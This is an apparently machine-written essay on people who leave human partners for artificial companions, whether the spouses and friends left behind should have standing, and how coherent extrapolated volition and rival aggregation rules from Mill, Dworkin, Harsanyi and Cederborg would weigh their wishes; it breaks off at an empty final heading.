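# When people leave one another for artificial partners: the effects on others, and whether an aggregated extrapolated volition should count them

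## Artificial partners, the people left behind, and extrapolated volition

An artificial partner is a simulated friend or lover. Today it is usually a chatbot playing a girlfriend or boyfriend, but in philosophy and fiction it can be a machine indistinguishable from a human spouse. Most research on the subject is about whether such partners are good for their users. But someone who gives up human company for a simulation also leaves behind people who wanted that company, and philosophers disagree about whether those people should have a say. The disagreement becomes more pressing if a very powerful AI could one day supply an ideal partner to anyone who asked, because its makers would have to decide beforehand what it should do when one person wants to leave and another wants them to stay.

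### Adam, Beth and the others

Adam is married to Beth and plays every week in a trio with two old friends, Carl and Dora. He acquires an artificial partner that is funnier than Beth, more patient than Carl or Dora, and never tired. Within a year he has moved out and stopped answering messages. He has broken no law and he is content. This example assumes that the artificial partner has no feelings. If it did, it would have interests too, which would change the case.

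Beth loses her husband's daily company, the other person who remembers their years together, and the children they had talked about having. Carl and Dora lose a friend and can no longer play as a trio. Strangers lose much less, and mostly without knowing it. A woman who would have met Adam after an ordinary divorce never meets him. A neighbour who would have asked him for a lift to the hospital has to ask somebody else, and the town has one fewer juror and one fewer blood donor. These losses to strangers are too small to notice when one Adam leaves, but they may be noticeable when a million do.

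Adam's retreat is complete, in that he replaces all human company with an artificial partner. In a partial retreat, he might stay married but spend three evenings a week with the chatbot, or stay in the trio and give up only human romance. Each partial retreat harms other people less, but partial retreats could easily be much more common, and outsiders would find them hard to tell apart from ordinary changes of habit.

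In economics, an externality is an effect of a choice on people who took no part in making it. Adam's departure has both good and bad externalities. Once he stops looking for human partners, the women who might have wanted him have one fewer man to meet, while the men who would have been his rivals have slightly better chances. These effects come from competition, so one side's loss comes with a gain for the other. But when the trio ends, Carl and Dora lose something that existed only while three people kept it going, and no rival trio benefits.

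Beth's loss is partly of each kind. The artificial partner beat her in a contest for Adam's attention, as a human rival might have, and most people think that someone who loses such a contest fairly has no claim. But she also lost a marriage she had helped make, and that is true however fair the contest was. Economists tend to disregard effects that reach others only through market prices ("pecuniary" externalities), because the gains and losses cancel in a market that works well. Dating has no prices, so it is far from obvious that this reasoning applies.

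Beth has standing if whoever decides must take her interest into account. Standing comes in grades. At the lowest, her interest has no weight, so her grief, though real, is no reason against Adam's going. If her interest has some weight, her loss counts against Adam's gain but may be outweighed. A right to compensation lets Adam go but obliges someone, whether Adam or the AI that supplied his partner, to make up for her loss as far as possible. A veto means that Adam may not go unless she agrees. People need not all have the same grade. Divorce law in much of the world already mixes grades. Beth can claim a share of the property but cannot keep Adam married to her, and Carl and Dora get nothing.

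The best-known thought experiment about simulated lives deliberately ignores the people left behind. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person whatever experiences they liked, and asked whether anyone should plug in for life. He wanted to find out whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. So he told readers to set aside duties to others, who could plug in too and would not need anyone to stay unplugged to serve them. That is a fair way to isolate his question, but it does not fit Beth, who could get an artificial partner of her own but wants Adam. Nozick went on to argue that people want to do things and be in contact with something real, not just have the experience of doing so. If he was right, offering Beth a machine does not replace what she has lost.

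### Volition and decision

One proposal is that a very powerful AI should handle such conflicts by asking what people would want if they understood their situation better. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduces this idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses A and asks for it, but the diamond is in B, so giving him what he asked for would not help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was.

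Likewise, Adam's decision is to leave. Whether leaving is also his volition depends on what, if anything, he has got wrong about the artificial partner, Beth, or what he will want in ten years.

The full proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), extends the idea from Fred to humankind, and from a fact about boxes to everything a person might come to see. Under CEV, a superintelligence would act on what people would wish under improved conditions, to the extent that those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky's formula has eight elements, the first four of which describe the improved person.

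The diamond example illustrates *knew more*. *Thought faster* also covers thinking better. Yudkowsky's example is a person who plans to get a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks but would prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. *Were more the people we wished we were* covers people's wishes about their own wishes. Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but tells himself that he would be protecting others. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. If that hope is extrapolated, the wish to kill disappears, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of Fred's volition. *Had grown up farther together* requires the AI to model people as they would develop in one another's company, since the person someone would become alone in a padded cell is a poor guide to what they want. This element is directly relevant to a man who chooses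 to stop living among other people.

The remaining four phrases describe how to read the result. *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges* means that if humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should keep the options open and wait. *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere* restricts action to matters on which many volitions agree and few strongly object, counting both how strong a wish is and how many people hold it. *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* lets people decide which of their desires go into the calculation; Beth might prefer to leave out her jealousy. *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* allows the procedure to revise or even replace itself.

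None of this entitles Beth to overrule Adam by appealing to his "real" wishes. Yudkowsky warns that people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too eager to interfere for other people's good. He thinks friends should extrapolate only as far as the other person would readily agree. If Adam has heard the argument and still disagrees, Beth can't claim to speak for him, though she can still speak for herself. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence that could read Adam's mind in detail would need different precautions and might be allowed to extrapolate further than a friend.

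### Why combine everyone's volitions

The AI cannot simply work out each person's volition and carry it out separately, because volitions can conflict. If Adam's extrapolated self still wants to go and Beth's still wants him to stay, no action satisfies both. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a milder example in which two people ask for juice and the helper can bring only one kind. It suggests that the helper look for a kind that both like or, failing that, a kind that one likes and the other does not much mind, with a coin toss to decide who wins. This compromise does not fit the marriage, because whichever of Adam and Beth loses would mind a lot.

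Arbital argues that an AI should extrapolate the volitions of all humanity, largely because a programmer who extrapolated only their own friends' volitions would be treating everyone else badly. It also gives a bargaining argument. Before anyone knows the results, Alice can say little to persuade third parties that the AI should follow her volition rather than Bob's, so extrapolating everyone's is the obvious option for them all to agree on.

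CEV also covers the many cases where people would not agree. In Arbital's example, nearly all people, on reflection, would want not to be turned into paperclips (a stock example of what a badly aimed superintelligence might do), but they would still differ about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the first and leave the second alone. How CEV should treat Adam's departure therefore depends largely on whether it is more like a pizza topping. Leaving seems to be his own business, but Beth's wish that he stay is only partly an external preference, meaning a preference about how someone else lives. It is also partly a wish about her own marriage, and the two are hard to separate. Yudkowsky has sided with people in Beth's position at least once, in his 2009 essay "Interpersonal Entanglement", where he worried that made-to-order mates would disconnect people from one another.

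CEV is an ideal to reason with, and no one has built a system that computes even one person's extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky treated the 2004 text as provisional, and added a note that he had an unexpected insight after two days, though the text was still not far off. Arbital recommends CEV only for a superintelligence whose makers are extremely confident that they can aim it at complicated goals, and advises against it for a first attempt. A CEV system would have an open-ended mission, which is harder to make safe than a limited task, and even phrases such as "know more" are complicated and full of value judgements when someone tries to specify them. One can still ask what CEV would imply for Adam and Beth, but the answer will be an argument about what people would want, which no existing system can check.

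### How many people use artificial partners now

In a survey by the Wheatley Institute, a research centre at Brigham Young University in Utah, 19% of respondents said they had chatted at least once with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner, as two of the researchers explain in the Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections*. Only 7% said they used such companions for sexual purposes. The news site Futurism gives the sample as 2,989 people. The survey appears to be the source of the often-repeated claim that one American adult in five uses a chatbot as a romantic partner. Psychiatric Times' *Falling in Love With a Chatbot* (2026) applies that claim to late 2025 without citing a source for it, though it cites the survey elsewhere. The survey is older than that, since the Wheatley Institute's press release for it, *Virtual Valentines*, is dated 13 February 2025.

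Even as a count of people who have tried it, 19% is probably too high. The researchers recruited an extra 1,000 adults aged 18 to 30. In that age group, 31% of men and 23% of women said yes, compared with 15% of older men and 10% of older women. If the sexes were equally represented, those rates average out at 19% only when about 45% of respondents are young, roughly double the true share among American adults. The researchers apparently didn't weight the results to correct for this, which would have given about 15 or 16%.

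Later surveys of American adults range from about 2% to 35%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what they asked. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", but a person could qualify by using a chatbot for amusement. Only 9% of these users, or about 2.4% of adults online, had used AI for romantic chat, according to the full tables, which Rainie and Husser (2026) published under the same title. The polling firm Verasight asked about use in *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* and about attachment in *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, and got very different answers. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Dirty Talk' Is the New Dating Trend* reports a Talker Research poll that asked about flirting. The survey closest to Adam and Beth's situation is in the Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* (2026),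 which looked at young adults who already had a human partner.

| What people reported | Share | Sample | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever chatted with a simulated romantic partner | 19% | 2,989 US adults | published February 2025 | Institute for Family Studies |
| Ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot | 6% | 1,000 US adults | November 2025 | Verasight |
| Ever used a companion app | 35% (8% frequently) | 1,000 US adults | May 2026 | Verasight |
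| Romantic chat with AI in the past six months | about 2.4% | 4,031 US adults online | May 2026 | Rainie and Husser |
| Ever had a flirty or romantic conversation with a chatbot | 11% | 2,000 US adults | July 2026 | IBTimes UK |
| Regular use of a simulated romantic partner, among those dating, engaged or married | 15% | from 2,431 US adults aged 18–30 | published May 2026 | Wheatley Institute |

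For Beth, it matters that more than half of the regular users in the last row had not fully told their human partner about their use, and that 69% said it was somewhat or extremely important that the partner never learn its full extent. The same release mentions a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 interacted with an AI girlfriend or boyfriend at least once a month. That survey may be the better guide to how common regular romantic use is among young people.

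The usual source on teenagers is a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on technology. Michael Robb's presentation of the survey says it was conducted in April and May 2025 and that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary for California school boards, reports that 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% daily. Few used companions for romance. The Post Millennial, a news site, puts romantic or flirtatious use at 8%, but its wording leaves unclear whether that is 8% of all the teenagers or of the third who used companions socially. The Pew Research Center asked a narrower question and got lower figures. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reports that 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice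 and 16% for casual conversation.

Gallup conducted the widest survey, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, while about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell from their data whether AI supplements human relationships or replaces them. Even high figures for companion use therefore do not show how many people are withdrawing from others.

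The artificial partners these people use are also far less capable than Adam's. Two thirds of the companion users in the Elon University survey mostly typed to their chatbots. Yurina Noguchi held a symbolic wedding in Japan in late 2025 with Klaus, an AI persona that appeared as an image on her phone. According to Psychiatric Times, sex robots still work more like automated dolls than agents, with limited movement and basic responses. Current use is therefore a poor guide to how many people would follow Adam if they could have a partner as good as his. Given the present choice, 59% of the companion users in the Elon survey would rather talk with friends and family, and 11% would rather talk with AI.

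## The view that the choice concerns the chooser alone

One answer to Beth is that she has no say in whether Adam leaves, and would have none even if millions of husbands left as he did. On this view, each person's company is their own to give or withhold, so withholding it takes nothing that belongs to anyone else. People who hold this view can accept that Beth, Carl and Dora are badly hurt, but they deny that this kind of hurt entitles anyone to a part in the decision.

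### Mill on obligations and losing rivals

The view comes mainly from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may not punish or compel an adult over conduct that affects nobody else's interests, or that affects other people only with their consent. Others may advise, plead with or avoid the adult, but the decision belongs to the adult alone.

Taken literally, this would protect almost nothing, as Mill knew. Nobody lives in complete isolation, so a man who ruins himself also hurts the people close to him. Mill accepted this and asked whether the man had broken a "distinct and assignable obligation" to someone. A father who spends his children's keep on drink wrongs them, and he would wrong them just as much by putting the money into a sound investment. So if Adam stopped supporting a child or ignored a jury summons, society could act against him for that, but not for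 having an artificial partner. Other losses, such as the town's slightly smaller supply of blood donors, break no specific duty and do no visible harm to any particular person. Mill thought society could bear such losses for the sake of freedom.

He was much harsher about a claim that resembles the one a fellow citizen might make against Adam. The secretary of a temperance association had argued that the drink trade violated his "social rights", partly by weakening a society from which he could claim "mutual aid and intercourse". Mill called this principle monstrous, because it would give everyone a vested interest in everyone else's moral, intellectual and physical perfection, and there is no interference it could not justify. (The social rights that the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee defends today are much narrower.)

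A rejected suitor suffers a definite loss, but the person he courted had no obligation to accept him. Suppose Edwin has courted Grace for a year and she turns him down for an artificial partner. Mill's last chapter covers people like Edwin. Whoever wins a competitive examination, or is preferred in any contest for something two people want, gains from someone else's disappointment. Mill thought society gives the losers no right, legal or moral, to protection from this kind of suffering, and should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

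His reason was that people in general do better when they can pursue their aims without worrying about disappointed rivals. This claim about consequences may be weaker when the rival is a machine. An examination has the benefit of putting abler people into posts. If Grace had chosen another man, that man would have stopped competing with Edwin for other partners, but an artificial partner takes Grace out of the pool without taking out a competitor. Still, it is hard to see how society could protect Edwin except by making Grace's alternatives worse so that he looked better by comparison, and few people would accept limiting her choices for that reason.

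Under Mill's exception for fraud, Edwin would have a fair complaint against a company that designed its artificial partners to lie to users about their human suitors, though still none against Grace. Mill also treated selling as a social act, and he declined to decide whether society may restrict people, such as the keepers of gambling-houses, who make a living by encouraging what it considers an evil. His argument therefore protects Grace's choice more securely than the company's business.

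Beth's position differs from a suitor's because Adam married her. Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian philosopher whom Mill admired, thought that either spouse should be able to end a marriage just by declaring a wish to end it. Mill found this too simple. He argued that someone who has encouraged another person to rely on him, and to stake part of her life on his staying, has moral obligations to her, and that any children add more. Other considerations can override these obligations, but he can't ignore them. Mill did not think they required anyone to stay regardless of his own happiness, and he thought they should make little difference to the legal freedom to leave. So Adam should give Beth's interest great weight when he decides, though a court should give it hardly any. This gives her more than the lowest grade of standing, even on Mill's version of the view.

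### Whether wishes about other people should count

Mill was writing about what society may force people to do. A procedure that combines everyone's preferences raises the earlier question of whether to include preferences about how other people live. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that they should not be included. He called them external preferences, and contrasted them with personal preferences, which are for goods or opportunities for oneself. Utilitarianism, the theory that the best decision is the one that satisfies people's preferences most overall, is attractive largely because it counts everyone equally. Dworkin thought it loses this attraction once it includes external preferences, because a person's chances of getting what they want then depend partly on how much others like them or approve of how they live. He called this a form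 of double counting.

Suppose a town must decide whether to allow artificial partners. Five residents want one, each with a strength of 10. Four others would each lose a spouse or close friend, and each objects with a strength of 10. Forty strangers would lose nothing but find the practice degrading, and each objects with a strength of 1.

| Preferences counted | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
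| Personal only | 5 × 10 = 50 | 4 × 10 = 40 | Allow |
| Personal and external | 5 × 10 = 50 | 4 × 10 + 40 × 1 = 80 | Forbid |

The strangers have doubled the objectors' weight, as if each of the four people with something to lose had two votes and each of the five who wanted an artificial partner had one.

The best-known reply is H. L. A. Hart's essay "Between Utility and Rights" (1979), which appears in Nino's anthology *Rights* (1992). Dworkin had used the example of a swimming pool that swimmers want for themselves and some non-swimmers want on the swimmers' behalf. Hart pointed out that counting both groups' preferences counts each person only once, and that leaving out the non-swimmers' preferences would undercount them. He also mentioned the 1967 reform of the law on homosexuality in England, where the disinterested support of heterosexual liberals may well have decided the outcome.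 Opponents of the reform could hardly have complained that counting this support was unfair to them.

Hart was right about the arithmetic, since each stranger in the town adds 1 to the total and no one adds the same preference twice. If counting the strangers is wrong, it must be because of what they want, not because they want it for someone else. Hart drew this conclusion too, but he doubted that denying a liberty always expresses contempt. The losers of a fair vote may simply have too few supporters, and can try to win more. He also noticed that Dworkin's theory oddly gives people fewer rights in a more tolerant society, because it holds that rights exist to block prejudices that would otherwise tip the balance. Adam would have a right to an artificial partner only if his neighbours disapproved of it.

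Dworkin's later essay, "Is There a Right to Pornography?" (1981), contains an argument that does not depend on double counting. A constitution that counted Sarah's preferences twice would plainly be unequal. Suppose instead that the constitution treats everyone alike, but many people adore Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. If their wish goes into the calculation, Sarah again gets more than she otherwise would. The same problem arises with a Nazi who wants Jewish people's preferences to count for less. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so they must regard the Nazi's view as false and oppose it. Dworkin thought they could not consistently do so while also trying to satisfy the preference that expresses it.

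An obvious objection is that counting a preference doesn't require agreeing with it. Dworkin thought this couldn't defend utilitarianism as a full theory of justice, because accepting such a theory means rejecting its rivals. But he conceded that a thinner theory, only about how a community should choose its constitution, would involve no contradiction. CEV is arguably closer to the thinner kind, since people's extrapolated wishes can change the procedure itself. The charge of inconsistency is therefore weaker against CEV than against utilitarianism as a full theory, and anyone who wants CEV to exclude the strangers' disapproval needs another reason.

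One possible reason is the right Dworkin was defending, the right to moral independence. It forbids putting people at a disadvantage merely because others think their way of living is ignoble or wrong, and it holds even if the community would be better off without it. This would exclude the forty strangers but not the four residents who stood to lose someone. In discussing the public display of pornography, Dworkin distinguished opinions about how other people should live from people's wishes about the character of their own sexual lives, and he thought that ignoring those wishes would be unfair to the people who held them. Where the two were mixed, he would allow a restriction only if the people it restricted would not see it as doing them serious damage. A ban on Adam's artificial partner would almost certainly fail that condition.

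The economist John Harsanyi, in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), proposed an exclusion that is easier to reconcile with Hart's criticism, because it depends on what people want. He excluded clearly antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but counted a person's other preferences in full. He regarded utilitarianism as an expression of goodwill among the members of a moral community, and thought the hostile part of a person's character should have no say in it. His rule would therefore ignore any wish of Beth's that Adam be miserable without her, but would count her wish to have him home. In later work he also excluded people's benevolent preferences about others.

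### Is "I want Adam's company" an external preference?

Beth's wish looks personal by Dworkin's definition, because she herself enjoys Adam's company and could want it without having any opinion about how married men ought to live. But personal preferences can depend on external ones. In an example Hart took from Dworkin, a white man wants to mix only with white people because he is prejudiced against black people. Dworkin would exclude that preference even though it concerns the man's own company.

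If Beth would be just as unhappy had Adam left to join a monastery, her wish does not depend on disapproval of artificial partners. If she could have accepted losing him to another person but not to a machine, part of her objection may be a view about how Adam should live. Even that is uncertain, because she might find losing him to a machine more humiliating, and that humiliation would be an effect on her.

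Even with all disapproval removed, Beth's wish is still about Adam. Someone can give her a warm house without changing anyone else's life much, but she can have Adam's company only if he spends his evenings with her. In that sense, her wish is both personal and external. But Dworkin's reasons for excluding external preferences do not apply to it, since Beth does not want Adam's preferences to count for less than hers and need not think his way of life ignoble. Her wish should count as a personal one, though Adam's wish to go may still outweigh it.

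### Why nobody is owed love

A different argument doesn't require sorting Beth's wishes into kinds. If she had a right to Adam's love, he would have a duty to love her. But people cannot love on demand, and affection shown only out of duty is usually not what the other person wanted. Adam could still come home, talk at supper and share a bed, but to enforce that, somebody would need control over his time, attention and body. Almost everyone thinks that is too much power to have over another adult, however lonely the person who wants it. The argument applies to friends as well as spouses, so by the same reasoning Carl and Dora have no right to Adam's evenings.

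The philosopher Amia Srinivasan considers a version of this view in her essay "Does anyone have the right to sex?" (*London Review of Books*, 2018). She begins with Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California in 2014 and blamed women for rejecting him. Srinivasan takes it as settled that nobody is obliged to have sex with anyone else and that nobody has a right to be desired. But she thinks that who gets desired is a political question, because desire tends to follow patterns of domination and exclusion. She imagines a child whose classmates share their sandwiches with one another but not with her, perhaps because she is brown, fat or disabled. No classmate owes her a sandwich, but that reply would hardly satisfy a parent. Srinivasan thinks sex differs from sandwiches because nobody may be made to share it, but she uses the comparison to show that a choice can be open to criticism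 even when nobody had a duty to choose otherwise.

Her distinction fits retreat quite well. If artificial partners left members of a despised group with hardly anyone to date, it would be reasonable to ask why people found them so easy to replace and to try to change the attitudes responsible, but that would not mean any particular person had to date them.

The argument that nobody is owed love is very strong against a veto but much weaker as a reason for giving Beth no standing at all, because a loss can matter even if nobody had a duty to prevent it. No one owes a lonely widower a friend, but a town deciding whether to close his social club should still consider his loneliness. Similarly, a superintelligence deciding what to offer people could take account of Beth's loss and offer her help without enforcing a duty on Adam.

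### Suing the rival

American law used to give Beth more than this. Under a tort (a civil wrong for which a person can sue) called alienation of affections, a deserted spouse could claim damages from a third party who had destroyed the love in a marriage. The plaintiff had to show that there had been real affection and that the defendant's wrongful conduct had caused its loss. The defendant was usually a lover, but some plaintiffs sued their parents-in-law. The tort never forced the departing spouse to return.

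Indiana abolished the tort of alienation of affections by statute in 1935, and most other states followed, through either their legislatures or their courts. Critics complained that people used the threat of a scandalous trial for blackmail, that juries had no sensible way of valuing lost affection in money, and that the suits did not save marriages. They also objected to the tort's origins in a husband's claim to his wife's services, which treated her much like a servant lured away by a rival employer. Iowa's supreme court abolished the tort in *Fundermann v. Mickelson* (1981), reasoning that a spouse's love is not property that anyone can steal.

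Only some of these reasons bear on what a superintelligence should do. Blackmail and guesswork by juries are faults of human courts, and an AI that knew what had happened in the marriage might avoid them. The point about property would still apply, but it shows only that Beth did not own Adam's affection. She could still have lost something that deserves compensation. The history is therefore better evidence against letting her sue than against giving her any standing.

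The tort survives in a handful of states. In *Fitch v. Valentine* (2007), Mississippi's supreme court declined to abolish it and upheld a jury's award of about $750,000 against a wife's lover. North Carolina is the state best known for such suits, but its statute allows them only against a "natural person", meaning a human being. Beth could sue a woman who had lured Adam away there, but not a chatbot or the company that made it. No court appears to have applied the tort to a chatbot in a reported case. A plaintiff elsewhere would have to persuade a court that a company selling the same product to everyone had wrongfully interfered with one marriage, which would be difficult unless the product had been urging users to leave their spouses.

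### Cederborg's rule

Thomas Cederborg proposed a version of the view designed for a superintelligence in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). He did so after finding that one version of CEV, in which a delegate for each person bargains and votes in a parliament, favours people who want to hurt others. Under his rule, the AI takes a preference about Steve, who stands for any individual, into account only if the preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

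Cederborg thinks that Steve is in extreme danger without some such rule. If an AI does what a group of billions wants, other people decide which preferences about Steve it adopts, as they decide everything else, and his own influence is negligible. Some of those people may sincerely believe that heretics like him deserve to suffer as much as possible. A very capable AI that adopted even part of that wish could treat him far worse than any human government could. Cederborg argues that this danger comes from the idea of an AI that does what a group wants, whatever the details of the design. Since a design can avoid the danger by giving each person influence over the preferences the AI adopts about them, he thinks that almost anyone in Steve's position should oppose launching an AI without this feature. He considers such influence necessary for safety but not sufficient, and he accepts that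 an AI designed this way would no longer do what the group wants and so would not be a form of CEV.

Beth does not want to torture anybody, so this argument may not support a rule that applies to her. Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, however, may not cover Cederborg's fanatics, because they need not feel malicious. They think they are asking for justice, and an AI that excluded only "clearly antisocial" preferences would have to decide that they were wrong about this. Cederborg's rule lets the potential victim decide instead. That is a good reason to prefer it in the case of the fanatics, but it may also lead the AI to ignore harmless wishes about other people, possibly including Beth's.

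Beth probably has several wishes at once, and the three proposals treat them differently.

| Beth's wish | Dworkin in 1977 | Harsanyi in 1977 | Cederborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| To go on having supper with Adam | Counts | Counts | Depends on whether it is about Adam or about her own life |
| That Adam not live with a machine, because it is degrading | Excluded | Counts, unless it comes from malice | Excluded, unless Adam approves |
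| That Adam not end up ill and alone | Excluded | Counts | Counts |
| That Adam be miserable without her | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, unless Adam approves |

The third row shows that Cederborg's rule protects Adam less than Mill's principle does in one respect. Under Cederborg's rule, concern for Adam's well-being counts even if he does not want it to, so Beth could ask the AI to keep him at home for his own good. Mill thought other people's concern justified advice and persuasion but never compulsion. The AI would also have to distinguish real concern from disapproval presented as concern, and the two are often mixed in a marriage.

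The verdict on the first row depends entirely on how the AI classifies Beth's wish to have supper with Adam. If the wish is about Adam, it does not count, because he would not approve of it and it is not mainly concern for him. Beth then has the lowest grade of standing regarding his company. If the wish is about her own evenings and her own marriage, Cederborg's rule does not apply, and the wish counts at full strength against Adam's wish to leave. Both readings are common sense but give opposite results, although Cederborg says that essentially any common-sense reading of his terms protects people from the fanatics.

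Treating Beth's wish that the marriage continue as a wish about both of them does not help much. Adam would block it, but his wish to end the marriage is also about both of them, so Beth could block that too. The AI would have to ignore what each wanted from the other and would have no guidance about whether they should live together.

It can't settle the matter by looking at how people phrase their wishes, either, because a fanatic could say he only wants to live his own life in a world without heretics. A better test might be to ask who would have to act differently for a wish to come true. Beth's wish requires Adam to come home, whereas his wish to leave requires only that she let him go. By this test, only her wish is about the other person, so he may leave. This agrees with Mill, who thought people have a right to choose the company they find most acceptable and to avoid the rest. But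 the test assumes that withdrawing from someone does nothing to them, and Beth, who built her life around the marriage, would dispute that.

Some of her wishes would count in full under Cederborg's rule, because they are about her own life and require nothing of Adam. She may want help with the loneliness he has left her with, for example, or the chance to meet someone new.

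## The view that those left behind must be counted

People who want those left behind to be counted claim that whoever decides what artificial partners to offer has to weigh how the offer affects everybody else. They think a superintelligence that offered Beth only comfort and introductions would ignore most of what she has lost. But few of them would let her keep Adam at home against his will.

### Opposite sides of the galaxy

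Yudkowsky's *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009) criticises a utopia from an internet chat, where somebody remarked that living in a volcano lair with "catgirls" would be a great improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky half agreed, and thought many grander visions of the future sounded less enjoyable. He objected only to the catgirls, his word for romantic partners that, like Adam's, are not sentient.

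Yudkowsky called romance a main form of multiplayer fun, and perhaps the most complicated thing people do. It has something in common with being kind to friends, negotiating with allies and outwitting enemies, and sympathy ties lovers' feelings together, so that one winces when the other does. If people got the pleasure of romance from something without a mind, that pleasure would become simpler. Yudkowsky feared that losing even one major value could make human life sterile, and he wanted to protect this one.

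A commenter replied that a well-designed artificial partner need not be simple. The world's best chess player might find a computer a more interesting opponent than any person, though the computer feels nothing. This is a fair point about complexity, but it doesn't answer the concern about sympathy, since an artificial partner has no feelings to share. Even if Adam's life did become simpler, the loss would be mainly his, so it is not a reason to give Beth a say.

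Yudkowsky brings other people into the essay when he explains why human couples are often unhappy. Men's and women's reproductive interests conflict, so evolution did not shape either sex to please the other, but a manufacturer could design an artificial partner to do so. He found it easy to imagine men withdrawing to artificial women and women to artificial men, until the men lived on the east side of the galaxy and the women on the west, and two new species developed separately. He thought this sad, and would have preferred a few psychological nudges to help the sexes get along.

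Nobody in Yudkowsky's galaxy is left behind, because men and women all prefer their artificial partners to one another and no one wants the others back. If there is a loss, it is to humankind as a whole. Beth still wants Adam, so she has a stronger complaint than anyone in that galaxy.

Yudkowsky concedes at the end of the essay that, although he wanted humankind to stay together, at least for as far ahead as he could see, he could not quite argue that such a wish should be "binding on someone who doesn't have it". This rules out a veto but leaves room for the lower grades of standing, because a wish can count in a decision without binding those who disagree, as a vote counts even when it is on the losing side. But the essay contains no argument that the wish should have any particular weight against Adam's. The wish is about the shape of humankind, which makes it close to what Dworkin called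 an external preference. Yudkowsky supported it mainly by saying how the alternative made him feel, whereas Beth can point to her marriage.

The concession also applies only to people who really lack the wish. Yudkowsky mentions a friend who wanted to spend a million years with catgirls but had changed his mind two years later, without having tried it. One case is weak evidence, but people can clearly be wrong about how long such a preference will last.

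### Why CEV starts with everyone

The 2004 essay on CEV offers those left behind a firmer role, because they would have a part in writing the rules. Yudkowsky considered an AI that would extrapolate each person's volition separately and give everyone their own wish. He thought this might make sense as a final arrangement but not as a starting point. The programmers would have to write rules in advance about who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. No individual's volition could change those rules afterwards, so any mistake would be permanent. A collective process can revise its own rules, and could also make each person sovereign over their own life. Humankind could therefore move from the collective arrangement to the individual one but not back. Yudkowsky said that he would start with individuals if the reverse were true.

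If the programmers had set a rule that any adult may withdraw from all others at will, nobody could have acted on Beth's objection. If the process starts from everyone's volition instead, hers is one of those that decide whether to adopt that rule. This gives her real standing, but only in choosing the rules for everyone. She has no claim on Adam in particular, and the collective might well decide that he can leave.

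The one-way argument is weaker than it first appears, because nearly all sovereign individuals could agree to share a set of rules. They could not bind a person who refused to join, but a libertarian would regard that as the purpose of the arrangement. Yudkowsky has a partial answer, which is that the programmers would still have fixed who can make an agreement and on what terms. That is a good reason for letting people revise those terms later, but much less clearly a reason for letting them revise Adam's freedom to leave.

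Starting collectively may also close off options. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish on reflection, there was a real possibility they would rewrite the process to include only themselves. The excluded 20% would then have no way back in.

Christian Rovner, who had sent in questions about the proposal, was uncomfortable with this because he wanted a minority to have power over themselves but not over others. Yudkowsky answered that this limit would already build the individual arrangement into the design. When Rovner said that libertarians do not impose their will on anyone, Yudkowsky asked him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. He accepted that if libertarianism is correct, it is wrong to design a process that allows coercion, but he was too unsure to settle the question for everybody. He expected humanity to add a bill of rights,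 but declined to write one himself because he thought he would get at least three rights in ten wrong. The only check he would allow was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off but could not change the outcome.

This is admirably cautious, but it is not neutral between Adam and Beth. Letting everyone's volition influence whether people may withdraw assumes that withdrawal is other people's business, at least until they decide it isn't. Yudkowsky made the general point that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision.

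He also doubted the individual arrangement because he thought the possibility of people affecting one another without consent was too deep a part of human existence to throw away lightly. He had once wanted to rule out even the smallest such contact, but had come to think that much of human nature would disappear with it, including some of the better parts. If some such contact remained, people might have to pay attention to the course of humankind instead of living in a cave forever without fear, which he suggested might not be a bad thing.

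Adam, alone with his artificial partner, is much like the man in the cave. But his leaving also affects Beth without her consent. Anyone who wants people to keep affecting one another in this way has to accept that some of them will leave. The remark better supports a limit on how far people may isolate themselves, so that Beth can at least still try to contact Adam.

Yudkowsky's main example is about infants. A six-month-old has no wish to become a human adult. Its parents want that, and its genes evolved to bring it about. An AI that followed only the infant's volition might turn it into something clever and strange. Yudkowsky imagined the Last Judge seeing the parents weep and deciding whether to shut the AI down. Most people would probably shut it down, but largely because they would think the infant had lost something before it could choose. Adam can choose, so the parents' case does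 not carry over to Beth's.

### A right to human company

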